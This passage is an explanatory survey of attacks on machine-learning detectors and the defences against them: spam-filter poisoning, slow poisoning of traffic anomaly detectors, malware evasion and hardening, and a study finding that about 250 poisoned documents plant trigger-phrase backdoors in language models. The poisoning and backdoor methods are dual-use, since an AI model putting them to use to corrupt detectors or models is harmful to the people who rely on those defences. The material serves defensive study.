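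The dictionary attack puts a whole word list in each message. No genuine email contains 90,000 different words, but SpamBayes keeps a separate count for each word, so it cannot detect that the combination is unrealistic.

Nelson measured the effect on mailboxes of 10,000 messages from a public collection based on Enron email. When 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, used a 98,568-word English dictionary, the filter misclassified 18% of legitimate email. The figure was 19% with the 25,000 most common words from Usenet, a list only a quarter as long, which includes slang and misspellings that people use in email but dictionaries leave out. It rose to 37% with the 90,000-word Usenet list and to 96% in a simulated attack with every possible token.

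The 1% figure understates the size of these attacks. The 204 dictionary messages in one attack contained seven times as many tokens as the whole original training set. Deleting very long messages before training may not be a reliable defense. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, but the collection was missing many attachments, so real mail may be longer. An attacker could also spread the dictionary over more messages.

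Header tokens can let an attacker train a spam filter to accept spam. Nelson combined the text of ordinary emails with the headers of a particular spam message and trained the filter on these emails, labelled as ham. When they made up 1% of the training set, the filter failed to recognise more than 80% of later spam with the same headers, up from about 10%. The attack requires users to accept the messages as legitimate, which Nelson considers less plausible than users marking a word list as spam.

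Between 2006 and 2010, Nelson's colleagues received several emails that consisted of unconnected words and advertised nothing. Nelson suspected the emails were attacks on their filters, but had not seen as many as it would take to poison a large commercial service.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

A dictionary message harms the filter so broadly that a defender can measure the harm. The defence Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains one filter without a suspect message and another with it, then compares them on a quiz set of messages whose labels are known. Nelson repeated this with three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages. RONI discarded a message if its effect on accuracy was more than three standard deviations below the median effect of ordinary messages.

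The table shows what happened to ham in mailboxes of about 1,000 messages when attack messages made up 1% of the training set.

| Attack and defence | Labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary, no defence | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words, no defence | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token, no defence | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
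| Any of the three attacks, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

RONI caught every dictionary message. It also discarded about 3% of ordinary messages, which explains the small loss of accuracy on ham. Accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because some of the discarded messages had been making the filter less accurate. RONI takes a lot of computation because it trains several filters for every suspect message.

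RONI was much weaker against an attack on one particular email. When the attacker knew every word of the target, the unprotected filter labelled none of the targets as ham, and the filter with RONI labelled 21% correctly. The defence removed only a quarter of these attack messages. RONI can detect damage only to messages like those in its quiz set, and the target had not arrived yet. It therefore makes its own distributional assumption, that future mail will resemble the quiz set. For the same reason, it may discard the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs to learn from.

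Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the thresholds for ham and spam to suit the poisoned scores. The filter then never labelled ham as spam, but even at 1% contamination it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", which would have left users to sort that mail themselves.

### Large steady flows and small spiky ones

Almost every link of the Abilene backbone network carries heavy traffic in every five-minute slot, so the data are not sparse in the way email is. Traffic is uneven across flows, where a flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one node and leaves at another. Abilene's 12 nodes give 144 flows, and the volume on a link is the sum of the flows routed over it. A few "elephant" flows account for most of the traffic and never stop, while the many "mouse" flows carry almost nothing most of the time and occasionally spike.

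Because a few flows dominate, the 54 link volumes tend to rise and fall together, which is why the detector can describe normal traffic with only four directions. PCA chooses the first direction as the unit vector *w* that maximises

Σ (w · (xₜ − c))²,

where xₜ holds the link volumes in time slot *t* and c is their average. It then repeats the search at right angles to the directions it has already found.

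Huang and colleagues write that their attack exploits the difference between elephants and mice, but they don't explain how. The square in the formula may explain it. Suppose a large flow alternates between 995 and 1,005 units, so its variance is 25. A small flow carries nothing in 99 slots out of 100 and 50 units in the other. Its average is half a unit, but its variance is 24.75. A little irregular traffic can therefore influence PCA nearly as much as the normal variation of a flow 2,000 times its size.

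In the poisoning attack, someone adds irregular traffic to the flow that will later carry a denial-of-service attack. This raises the flow's variance and tilts the subspace towards it. If the later attack has size δ and its direction makes an angle θ with the subspace, it adds a residual of

δ · sin θ.

The detector registers the full size of an attack at 90 degrees but only half at 30 degrees, so an attack at 30 degrees could be twice as large before it triggered an alarm.

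Nelson trained the detector on a week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and simulated an attack on every flow in every time slot of the following week, about 290,000 attacks in all. When an attacker who could see one entry point added 10% more traffic, the miss rate rose from 3.67% to 28%. With the same increase, a hypothetical attacker who knew all traffic, including future traffic, raised it to 38%. Even without poisoning, large attacks on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles could pass unnoticed because those flows lay so close to the normal subspace.

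Huang and colleagues point out that the poisoned data still mostly fit the assumption of a low-dimensional subspace. They mainly blame the training procedure, which relies too heavily on that assumption and lets a few extreme points determine where the subspace lies.

### Poisoning over several weeks

Normal traffic changes over time, so operators of such a detector retrain it regularly, for example every week on the previous week's data. Before retraining, they can discard any time slots the current detector flags. An attacker starts by adding only a little traffic, most of which goes unflagged and enters the next training set. The next detector is slightly more tolerant, so the attacker adds slightly more. Huang and colleagues call this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

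When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. With 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Making it miss half in a single week took an increase of about 18%. If the weekly increases compound, 5% a week comes to nearly 16% after three weeks, so the gradual attack adds almost as much traffic as the single-week attack but avoids a sudden jump. Under the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week.

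These figures come from simulated traffic whose underlying pattern stayed the same from week to week. Nelson had six months of real Abilene data but found that the traffic changed so much that PCA was often unreliable across weeks, even without an attack. The simulation was therefore easier for the detector than the real network would have been. The results also don't establish how much poisoning would add to the errors that ordinary changes in traffic already cause.

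### A measure that ignores extremes

Antidote, the defence against these attacks, replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. In the example, it is 5 for the large flow and 0 for the small flow, where the single spike has no effect because the other 99 values are equal. An attacker would have to control half the data to change this measure without limit. Antidote also chooses its alarm threshold with methods that extreme values barely affect.

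For any given amount of added traffic, Antidote missed about half as many attacks as PCA, which suggests it missed around 14% where PCA missed 28%. It performed almost as well as PCA on clean data and was already better with 5% added traffic. Under slow poisoning, with the added traffic growing by 2% a week, Antidote still missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than half. When the added traffic grew faster, Antidote's miss rate rose at first and then fell, because the additions became conspicuous enough for it to reject.

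Most of these tests used poison designed for PCA. The attacker with complete knowledge optimised the added traffic against PCA's variance measure, and this attack was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against Antidote. An attack optimised against the median might do better against Antidote. Adding a constant amount at random times, which requires no knowledge of the traffic, worked about as well against Antidote as against PCA. This attack shifts about half the data by the same amount, and a method built to ignore a minority of extreme points can't tell which half is normal.

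### Assumptions that evasion breaks too

Two different assumptions go by the name of independence. The first concerns the features of one object, as when SpamBayes treats each word in a message as separate evidence. The second concerns whole data points: one training message should tell the learner nothing about what the next will contain. Learning methods usually combine this second assumption with stationarity, the assumption that training data and later data come from the same distribution:

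P_train(x, y) = P_later(x, y),

where x is a feature vector and y its true label. If this holds, errors on a large sample set aside from the training data are a good guide to errors in use.

Both poisoning attacks violate the assumptions about data points. Dictionary messages come from a different distribution than normal mail, and the attacker's additions to the backbone depend on the traffic already there. An evasion attack violates stationarity by changing the data that arrives after training. A filter may have correctly learned that spam rarely contains the word "meeting", but this stops being true once spammers start adding that word. Huang and colleagues regard violations of stationarity as the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms. A designer can choose a method with weaker assumptions, but it will usually need more data to learn equally well.

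Good-word attacks, which pad spam with words typical of legitimate mail, also exploit the assumption that features are independent, because the filter counts each added word as separate evidence. Suppose a spam message has ten words that score 0.9 each, giving the message a score of almost 1. If the spammer adds ten words that score 0.1 each, the message score falls to 0.5, or "unsure". With twenty such words, it falls to about 0.10 and the message passes as ham, even though it still contains all ten original words. A filter that took account of combinations might learn that a sales pitch surrounded by office vocabulary is suspicious.

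SpamBayes partly limits this attack by using only the words with the most extreme scores, at most 150 per message. Its prior also prevents a simpler attack. Without the prior, a word seen only in ham would score exactly 0, and Nelson notes that including any such word in a spam message would cause the filter to misclassify it as ham.

Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes a filter with an even stronger independence assumption. POPFile counts every occurrence of a word, on the reasoning that a repeated word matters more. If a word is twice as common in ham as in spam, one occurrence halves the odds that a message is spam, and ten occurrences divide them by 1,024. In real writing, a word that has occurred once is likely to occur again, so the tenth occurrence adds little new evidence. SpamBayes avoids this weakness by recording only whether a word is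 present.

Retraining is the usual response when later data stop resembling the training data, but an attacker can exploit it by slowly poisoning the data, as in the Boiling Frog attack. Keeping all past data makes this much harder. For a simple anomaly detector that draws a sphere around normal data, Huang and colleagues showed that the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the sphere must move. But keeping all past data also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. In 2011, Huang and colleagues considered secure retraining an open problem.

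### About 250 documents

Anything one person writes is a minute share of the training data for a model that learns from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects language models from a small attacker. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

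The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the effect stayed about the same. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

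In the insertion model, whether this attack succeeds depends on the number of points the attacker adds, not on their share of the training set. A defender would therefore be wrong to assume that backdoors of this kind must get harder to plant as the training set grows.

SpamBayes behaves similarly for a word that never occurs in clean mail. After 100 attack messages containing the word are marked as spam, its raw score is 1 and its smoothed score is (0.5 + 100) / 101, or about 0.995. The scores are the same whether the mailbox holds ten thousand other messages or ten million, because no clean message contains the word and lowers them. A trigger phrase may also be effective because it is missing from clean data, but Souly and colleagues did not test that explanation, and a language model does not learn by counting words.

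In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, whereas clean mail without the poisoned word would leave that word's SpamBayes score unchanged. They also found that poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same training step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. SpamBayes has no such requirement, because the order of messages doesn't affect its scores.

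The finding covers narrow behaviours that are easy to measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards, or whether more complicated behaviours would need more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the finding that the number of documents needed stays constant to larger models is an extrapolation.

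### Malware detectors for changing data

The data a malware detector classifies change gradually even when nobody is targeting the detector, which violates the stationarity assumption. *SEED* (2026) notes that this change, called concept drift, affects harmless programs as well as malware, because both gain new functions. A detector must therefore keep learning, but experts can label only a limited number of new programs, and training on those can make the detector worse at classifying older ones.

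A detector that adapts well to drift may still be easy to attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested two attacks on AdvDA over five monthly updates. AdvDA learns from many older labelled programs and a few new ones. It learns an internal representation in which the two groups are hard to tell apart, so that what it learned from the old programs carries over to the new. PGD, the gradient attack, changed the feature vectors directly and evaded the unprotected detector every time. MalGuise, which alters Windows programs while keeping them working and uses only the detector's scores, succeeded 13% of the time.

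PGD never had to produce a working program, so the 13% is the better guide to what malware writers could achieve.

Li, Akil and Bertino then retrained the detector on altered examples. The best choice of examples depended on the attack:

| Retraining against | Only new programs altered | Old and new programs altered |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.6% of attacks succeed | As low as 3.2% |
| MalGuise | 5.1% of attacks succeed | 3.2%, but malware detection falls by 32–44% |

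Altering the old programs was essential against PGD. Against MalGuise, it helped only slightly, severely reduced detection of ordinary malware and required about 77 times as much computation for training. Neither defence helped against the attack it wasn't designed for. A detector retrained on altered vectors was still vulnerable to altered programs, which is consistent with what Berger and colleagues found for Android.

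Some systems add a separate drift detector, which flags programs that look too different from the training data for the classifier's label to be reliable. An attacker may then have to make a program look familiar as well as benign. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested evasion and poisoning against systems that combine the two. They found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently on drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone can't show how secure the combined system is.

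## Building detectors around what attackers cannot change

A detector retrained on one kind of altered program may still miss another kind, as happened with AdvDA. A designer can instead start from the attacker's limits. If malware can't work without a certain component, the detector can check for that component. If attackers can only add to a file, the designer can choose a detector whose score never falls when something is added.

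### Features that an attack needs

A conserved feature is one that the attacker cannot remove without defeating the attack's purpose. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, searched for such features in malicious PDFs. Two of their detectors, SL2013 (6,087 features) and Hidost (961 features), use yes-or-no features that record whether a PDF has an object at particular places in its internal structure. A third, a simplified copy of PDFrate, has 135 features that record only whether a value is zero.

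They found the conserved features by experiment:

1. They deleted one object from a malicious PDF and opened the file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does. If the file still behaved maliciously, they ruled out the object's feature.
2. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they tried again with an object from a harmless PDF in place of the original. The feature stayed on the list only if this also stopped the behaviour.
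3. They merged the lists from a set of malicious files. They dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the copy of PDFrate. Many concern JavaScript, which a PDF can run, and others concern the parts of the file that lead to the JavaScript code.

Ordinary statistics would have missed most of the eight conserved features. When Tong and colleagues reduced a linear version of SL2013 to its eight most useful features, only three were conserved, and the model had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A missing author name, for example, may be a good sign of malware because many attackers leave it out, but an attacker can add one in seconds.

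Conserved features also occur in harmless files. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features still missed 11% of malicious PDFs when it flagged 4% of harmless ones, which is too many false alarms for practical use. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used adversarial training in which the simulated attacker could change any feature except the conserved ones.

They tested the result with EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and uses the sandbox to check that the malware still works. The table shows how many of 100 malicious PDFs the attack failed to get past each detector.

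| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 2 |
| On altered vectors, with every feature changeable | 62 | 70 |
| On altered vectors, with conserved features fixed | 87 | 100 |
| On real PDFs altered by EvadeML | 96 | 98 |

Holding the conserved features fixed also preserved more of the detectors' accuracy on ordinary files. This is probably because a simulated attacker who can change every feature may delete the code that makes a file malicious, and training then teaches the detector to flag a feature vector that describes a harmless file.

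The choice of features to fix can greatly affect how many attacks a detector stops. An expert might have fixed only the JavaScript features. For SL2013, this worked better than fixing the full list and stopped all 100 attacks, but for Hidost it stopped only 53.

### When the attacker changes method

Tong and colleagues then tried attacks that were absent from the detectors' training data. One set of 376 files hid malicious JavaScript inside harmless PDFs, in parts of the structure that no SL2013 or Hidost feature covered. Another attack exploited a bug in the copy of PDFrate, which failed to recognise certain object names when they were written in an equivalent form. A detector that used only the four conserved features caught none of these files.

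The malware still needed its JavaScript, but the detector's features could miss it. A sandbox test can show that an attack depends on a component, but not that a feature always reveals that component. That depends on the software that computes the features. The designer can fix the naming bug by decoding names before computing the features. The other gap is harder to close because SL2013 and Hidost record only common places in a PDF's structure, and an attacker can use an uncommon one.

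The copy of PDFrate trained with its conserved features fixed still caught 98% of the files that exploited the bug, even though the attack had hidden those features. Tong and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

Detectors retrained on EvadeML's real PDFs did much worse when the attack changed. MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, evaded most of them every time, but it never evaded a detector trained on feature vectors with the conserved features fixed. Training on feature vectors had prepared detectors for a wider range of changes than training on real malicious files, which had taught them to withstand one attack.

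### Scores that additions cannot lower

Padding malware with harmless content works because most detectors count some features as evidence of innocence. A monotonic classifier doesn't. Its score f never falls when a feature rises:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A linear classifier with no negative weights is the simplest example. If an attacker adds ten components to a malicious program that scores 3, each adds zero or more to the score, so it stays at 3 or rises.

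This protects a detector only if attackers can't easily lower its features. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, reviewed the features of an earlier detector of Windows malware with this in mind. They kept 8 of its 13 categories, or about half of its 200,000 features. They dropped network addresses, for instance, because attackers can easily move to a different server. They also redesigned several features so that an attacker could only raise them:

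- An attacker can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program but can't easily get one for malware. The feature is therefore 1 when the signature is missing.
- An attacker can open extra files but may need all the files that the malware already opens. Yes-or-no features record whether the program opens at least 2 files, at least 4, at least 8 and so on.
- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. Switching from one packer to another would turn one feature off and another on, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.

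Averaged over five dates, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware and flagged 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% and flagged 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotonic detector also had fewer features, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from monotonicity and how much from removing features.

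A monotonic detector can be expected to lose some accuracy. Ransomware and a backup program both read and write most of the files on a disk. An ordinary detector might clear the backup program because it also has help pages and a settings menu, but a monotonic detector can't use these features to clear it, since an attacker could add them to ransomware.

A defender can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging whatever either one flags. In one combination, the monotonic detector caught 56% of malware, the ordinary one caught 69%, and together they caught 73% with about 1.1% false alarms. An attacker limited to the permitted changes may get past the ordinary detector but not the monotonic one, so the pair would still catch the 56%.

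Microsoft, crediting Incer and colleagues, explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. The protection depends on how hard those features are to remove, and Incer and colleagues concede that malware writers could probably find another way to do what an imported function does. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic detectors withstood insertions better than neural networks trained against both insertions and deletions, but the networks did better against attackers who could make any change.

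*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably processed features. This is plausible because the robust classifier's own verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, can serve as the only feature. No permitted change can lower it from 1 to 0, and a classifier that repeats it is monotonic. A designer therefore loses nothing in principle by considering only monotonic detectors, although it is difficult to find features that make one accurate.

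### Malware inside a harmless program

An attacker can also start with a harmless program and hide a little malicious code in it. If H is the set of yes-or-no features that the harmless program has and M is the set that the malicious code has, the combined program has the features H ∪ M. For a monotonic classifier,

f(H ∪ M) ≥ f(M).

If the detector would flag the malicious code on its own, it will also flag that code combined with a host program, however large and ordinary the program is.

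Monotonicity preserves only detections that the detector would already make, so it doesn't help when the detector wouldn't flag the malicious code on its own. Suppose a file manager reads files and uses the network, and the hidden code needs only those two abilities to steal documents. The hidden code then adds no new features, so the combined program has the same feature vector as the original file manager and gets the same label.

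### Keeping the highest value

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, argue that a monotonic detector need not be less accurate than an ordinary one. Their Android detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the names of permissions and system functions. A neural network converts each string *s* into a list of values φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. For every position in the list, the detector keeps only the highest value in the app S and then computes

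f(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · max φⱼ(s), with the maximum taken over all s in S and every wⱼ ≥ 0.

Suppose one suspicious string has a value of 3 and the attacker adds four harmless strings with a value of −1 each. A detector that adds up the values gets −1 and passes the app, while one that takes the maximum still gets 3.

MalSets also differs from earlier monotonic detectors in how it processes strings. Most Android detectors choose a fixed list of features during training and ignore all others. In the dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. MalSets uses a general text encoder that can assign values to strings it was not trained on, so features that a fixed list would leave out can still raise the score of new malware.

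MalSets was trained on apps from 2021, updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested on 30 months of later apps. Five kinds of attack could each add up to 100 pieces of harmless code, and none evaded it. That follows from the formula, so it is less informative than the accuracy comparison, in which no other detector did better both with and without an attack.

The attacks could only add. Herzog and colleagues leave out attackers who remove or disguise features, which they agree is feasible.

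### Capping the weights

Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin from 2017, keeps features that count in an app's favour but caps the size of every weight. In the earlier example of a linear score, lowering the score by 3 took at least 6 changes because no weight was larger than 0.5. With a cap of 0.1, it would take at least 30 changes. The cap can reduce accuracy because it stops the detector from relying heavily on its best evidence. In the 2020 Android experiment, Sec-SVM missed many more unaltered malicious apps than Drebin did.

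These minimums measure how many features an attacker must change, but the attacker's work depends on how many actions those changes take. One piece of code copied from a harmless app may switch on ten useful features, so three pieces could supply the 30 changes. A program also chooses and inserts the pieces, so the extra effort is small. The 2020 attack evaded Sec-SVM with every app it managed to build.

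A cap hinders attackers that choose poorly which code to add. McFadden and colleagues gave their attackers up to 20 attempts per app and a detector of the same type to practise on. An attacker that added code at random evaded an ordinary linear detector with 74.2% of apps and the capped Sec-SVM with 54.3%. REPLICANT, which had learned which code to add, evaded them with 99.1% and 98.2%.

### Decision trees that take costs into account

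A cap treats all features as equally easy to change. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, instead let the designer specify how far an attacker could feasibly raise or lower each feature. For each possible threshold in a tree, the method works out which malicious examples could cross it within those limits. It favors thresholds that still separate the classes after those examples have crossed.

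Suppose a detector must separate 100 spam accounts from normal ones. A threshold on the number of links catches 95 of them, but 80 of those could evade it by deleting one link. A threshold on account age catches 85, and only 5 of their owners could afford to buy an older account. Ordinary training would result in the link threshold, whereas cost-aware training would result in the age threshold because it would still catch 80 accounts after the spammers respond, compared with 15 for links.

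Chen and colleagues report that, in a test on Twitter spam, their method raised the cost of evasion to about ten times that of a baseline. The benefit depends on how well the designer estimates the attacker's costs. If old accounts become cheap, a tree that relies on account age loses its advantage and may be left with weaker evidence than it could have used.

### Training on examples that could not exist

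Most adversarial training uses altered vectors, many of which correspond to no real object. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether this training protects detectors against attacks that someone could carry out. The question matters because realistic examples are slow to generate. Their realistic attack on Windows malware took 45 seconds per example, while PGD, which changes vectors directly, took 0.002 seconds.

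They compared three applications:

- **Text.** The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. The unrealistic one changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", for instance. Such text can exist, but a proofreading program caught most of it.
- **Botnet traffic.** The realistic attack was FENCE, which obeys the rules that tie features together. The unrealistic one was PGD, and none of its vectors obeyed them.
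- **Windows malware.** The realistic attack changed program files and checked in a sandbox that they still worked. The unrealistic ones were PGD and MOEVA.

The table shows how many altered inputs the classifiers labelled correctly under the realistic attack. For malware, the unrealistic training is PGD.

| Task | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
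| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet traffic, gave partial protection for text and gave almost none for malware. Using four times as many unrealistic examples did not make the malware detector more robust, and training the text classifiers longer on misspellings never made them as robust as training on synonyms had.

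Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an example. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity was about 0.9 for text and between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic, but only 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the two attacks also moved examples by very different distances. The length of each move, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly labelled example of the class the attacker wanted to imitate, averaged 0.02 for PGD and 42 for the realistic attack.

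All of MOEVA's malware vectors obeyed the known rules, but training on those vectors left the detector at 75.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. The benefit of training depended on whether the examples resembled the changes that the attacker would make.

Two details of the design limit these results. FENCE also works on vectors, and nobody sent altered traffic, so the botnet test shows only that one attack on vectors can protect against another. For malware, the researchers generated the PGD examples with a neural network but used them to retrain a random forest, which may have made PGD less useful.

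A designer may be able to make altered feature vectors more useful for training without building real objects. *Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* describes a training method that varies the allowed changes according to how important each feature is and how features vary together, instead of allowing the same change to all of them. In experiments on malware, credit risk and spam, this method made classifiers more robust to realistic attacks than training with uniform changes did.

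### Word vectors that belong to no word

Developers of language models use a similar shortcut. A model first converts each token of text into a list of numbers, its word vector. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 such vectors, so almost every point between them matches no token. During training, developers can shift the vectors of a harmful request in the direction that makes the model most likely to comply, and train the model to refuse anyway. This takes much less computation than searching for real words with the same effect, because vectors, unlike words, can change smoothly.

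Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that training models on shifted vectors also made them more resistant to attacks written in real text. Later evidence suggests that this protection is incomplete. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, ran several attacks on each harmful request. At least one attack succeeded for more than 50% of requests under earlier defences, and for less than 20% when training combined shifted vectors with real adversarial text.

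The size of the shifts may explain part of the gap. Replacing a word moves its vector to another word's vector, while training usually covers only small shifts around the original. As a result, many training examples don't correspond to any text a person could type, and many inputs a person could type are left out.

### Training on a wider range of real changes

Realistic examples can also be too narrow, as EvadeML's were for PDFs. McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of generating them for Android. The 2020 attack always adds the code that lowers the score most, so its altered apps tend to resemble one another. REPLICANT tries many different sequences while it learns, and the researchers kept every successful app it produced along the way. They trained seven detectors for 15 rounds, using a new REPLICANT program in each round, and then attacked each detector with full access to it.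 The table shows the average share of malware that evaded detection.

| Attack on the finished detector | Trained on REPLICANT's apps | Trained on the 2020 attack's apps |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| 2020 attack | 16.3% | 35.6% |

REPLICANT's apps gave better protection on average, even against the other attack. Despite this better average, the 2020 attack still evaded the HCC detector with 51% of apps.

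Training on REPLICANT's apps lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Over three years without updates, the training raised the average score slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because the altered apps had prepared the detectors for some later changes in malware.

The protection depended heavily on which pieces of code the defender had used in training. In another test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the available pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. MalSets doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee covers every possible addition, including code the defender has never seen.

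Updates can also undo the protection. When the researchers updated the hardened detectors each month with ordinary new apps, the average F1 score over three years rose to 47.9, but an existing REPLICANT program's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update held the success rate to 0.6% and gave an F1 score of 49.0. The attack program had stopped learning before the updates began, so an attacker who kept adapting would probably do better.

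### Accuracy and robustness in 30 Windows detectors

EXE-Bench, which Ponte and colleagues published in July 2026, shows that a detector's accuracy on ordinary files may be a poor measure of its robustness. They trained all 30 detectors on the same programs from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on other programs from that period, on programs from 2019 to 2022, and on altered malware. The first two score columns give F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

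| Detector | Same period | Later programs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with expert-designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Network that reads about 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Network that reads about 2 megabytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Network that treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The first column alone shows almost no difference between these detectors. The decision trees did best on all three tests. Ponte and colleagues credit their features, which drew on experts' knowledge of Windows programs. Some of those features, such as the list of imported functions, may also change little when an attacker adds harmless bytes.

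Twenty-four of the detectors were versions of four neural networks with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that small changes can't alter the label. These defences classify many parts or noisy copies of a file and take a majority vote. They helped some weak networks a little but lowered the robustness of the best one from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62. The attacks could add megabytes of content, far more than the guarantees cover. Ponte and colleagues suspect that content from harmless programs also caused many of the votes to be "harmless". The researchers tested the certified detectors only with attacks they had designed for other detectors, so even these scores may be too high.

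The benchmark includes no adversarially trained detectors because training them would have taken too long. The fastest published method needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 programs. The decision trees took four minutes to train on about 600,000 programs once their features were ready.
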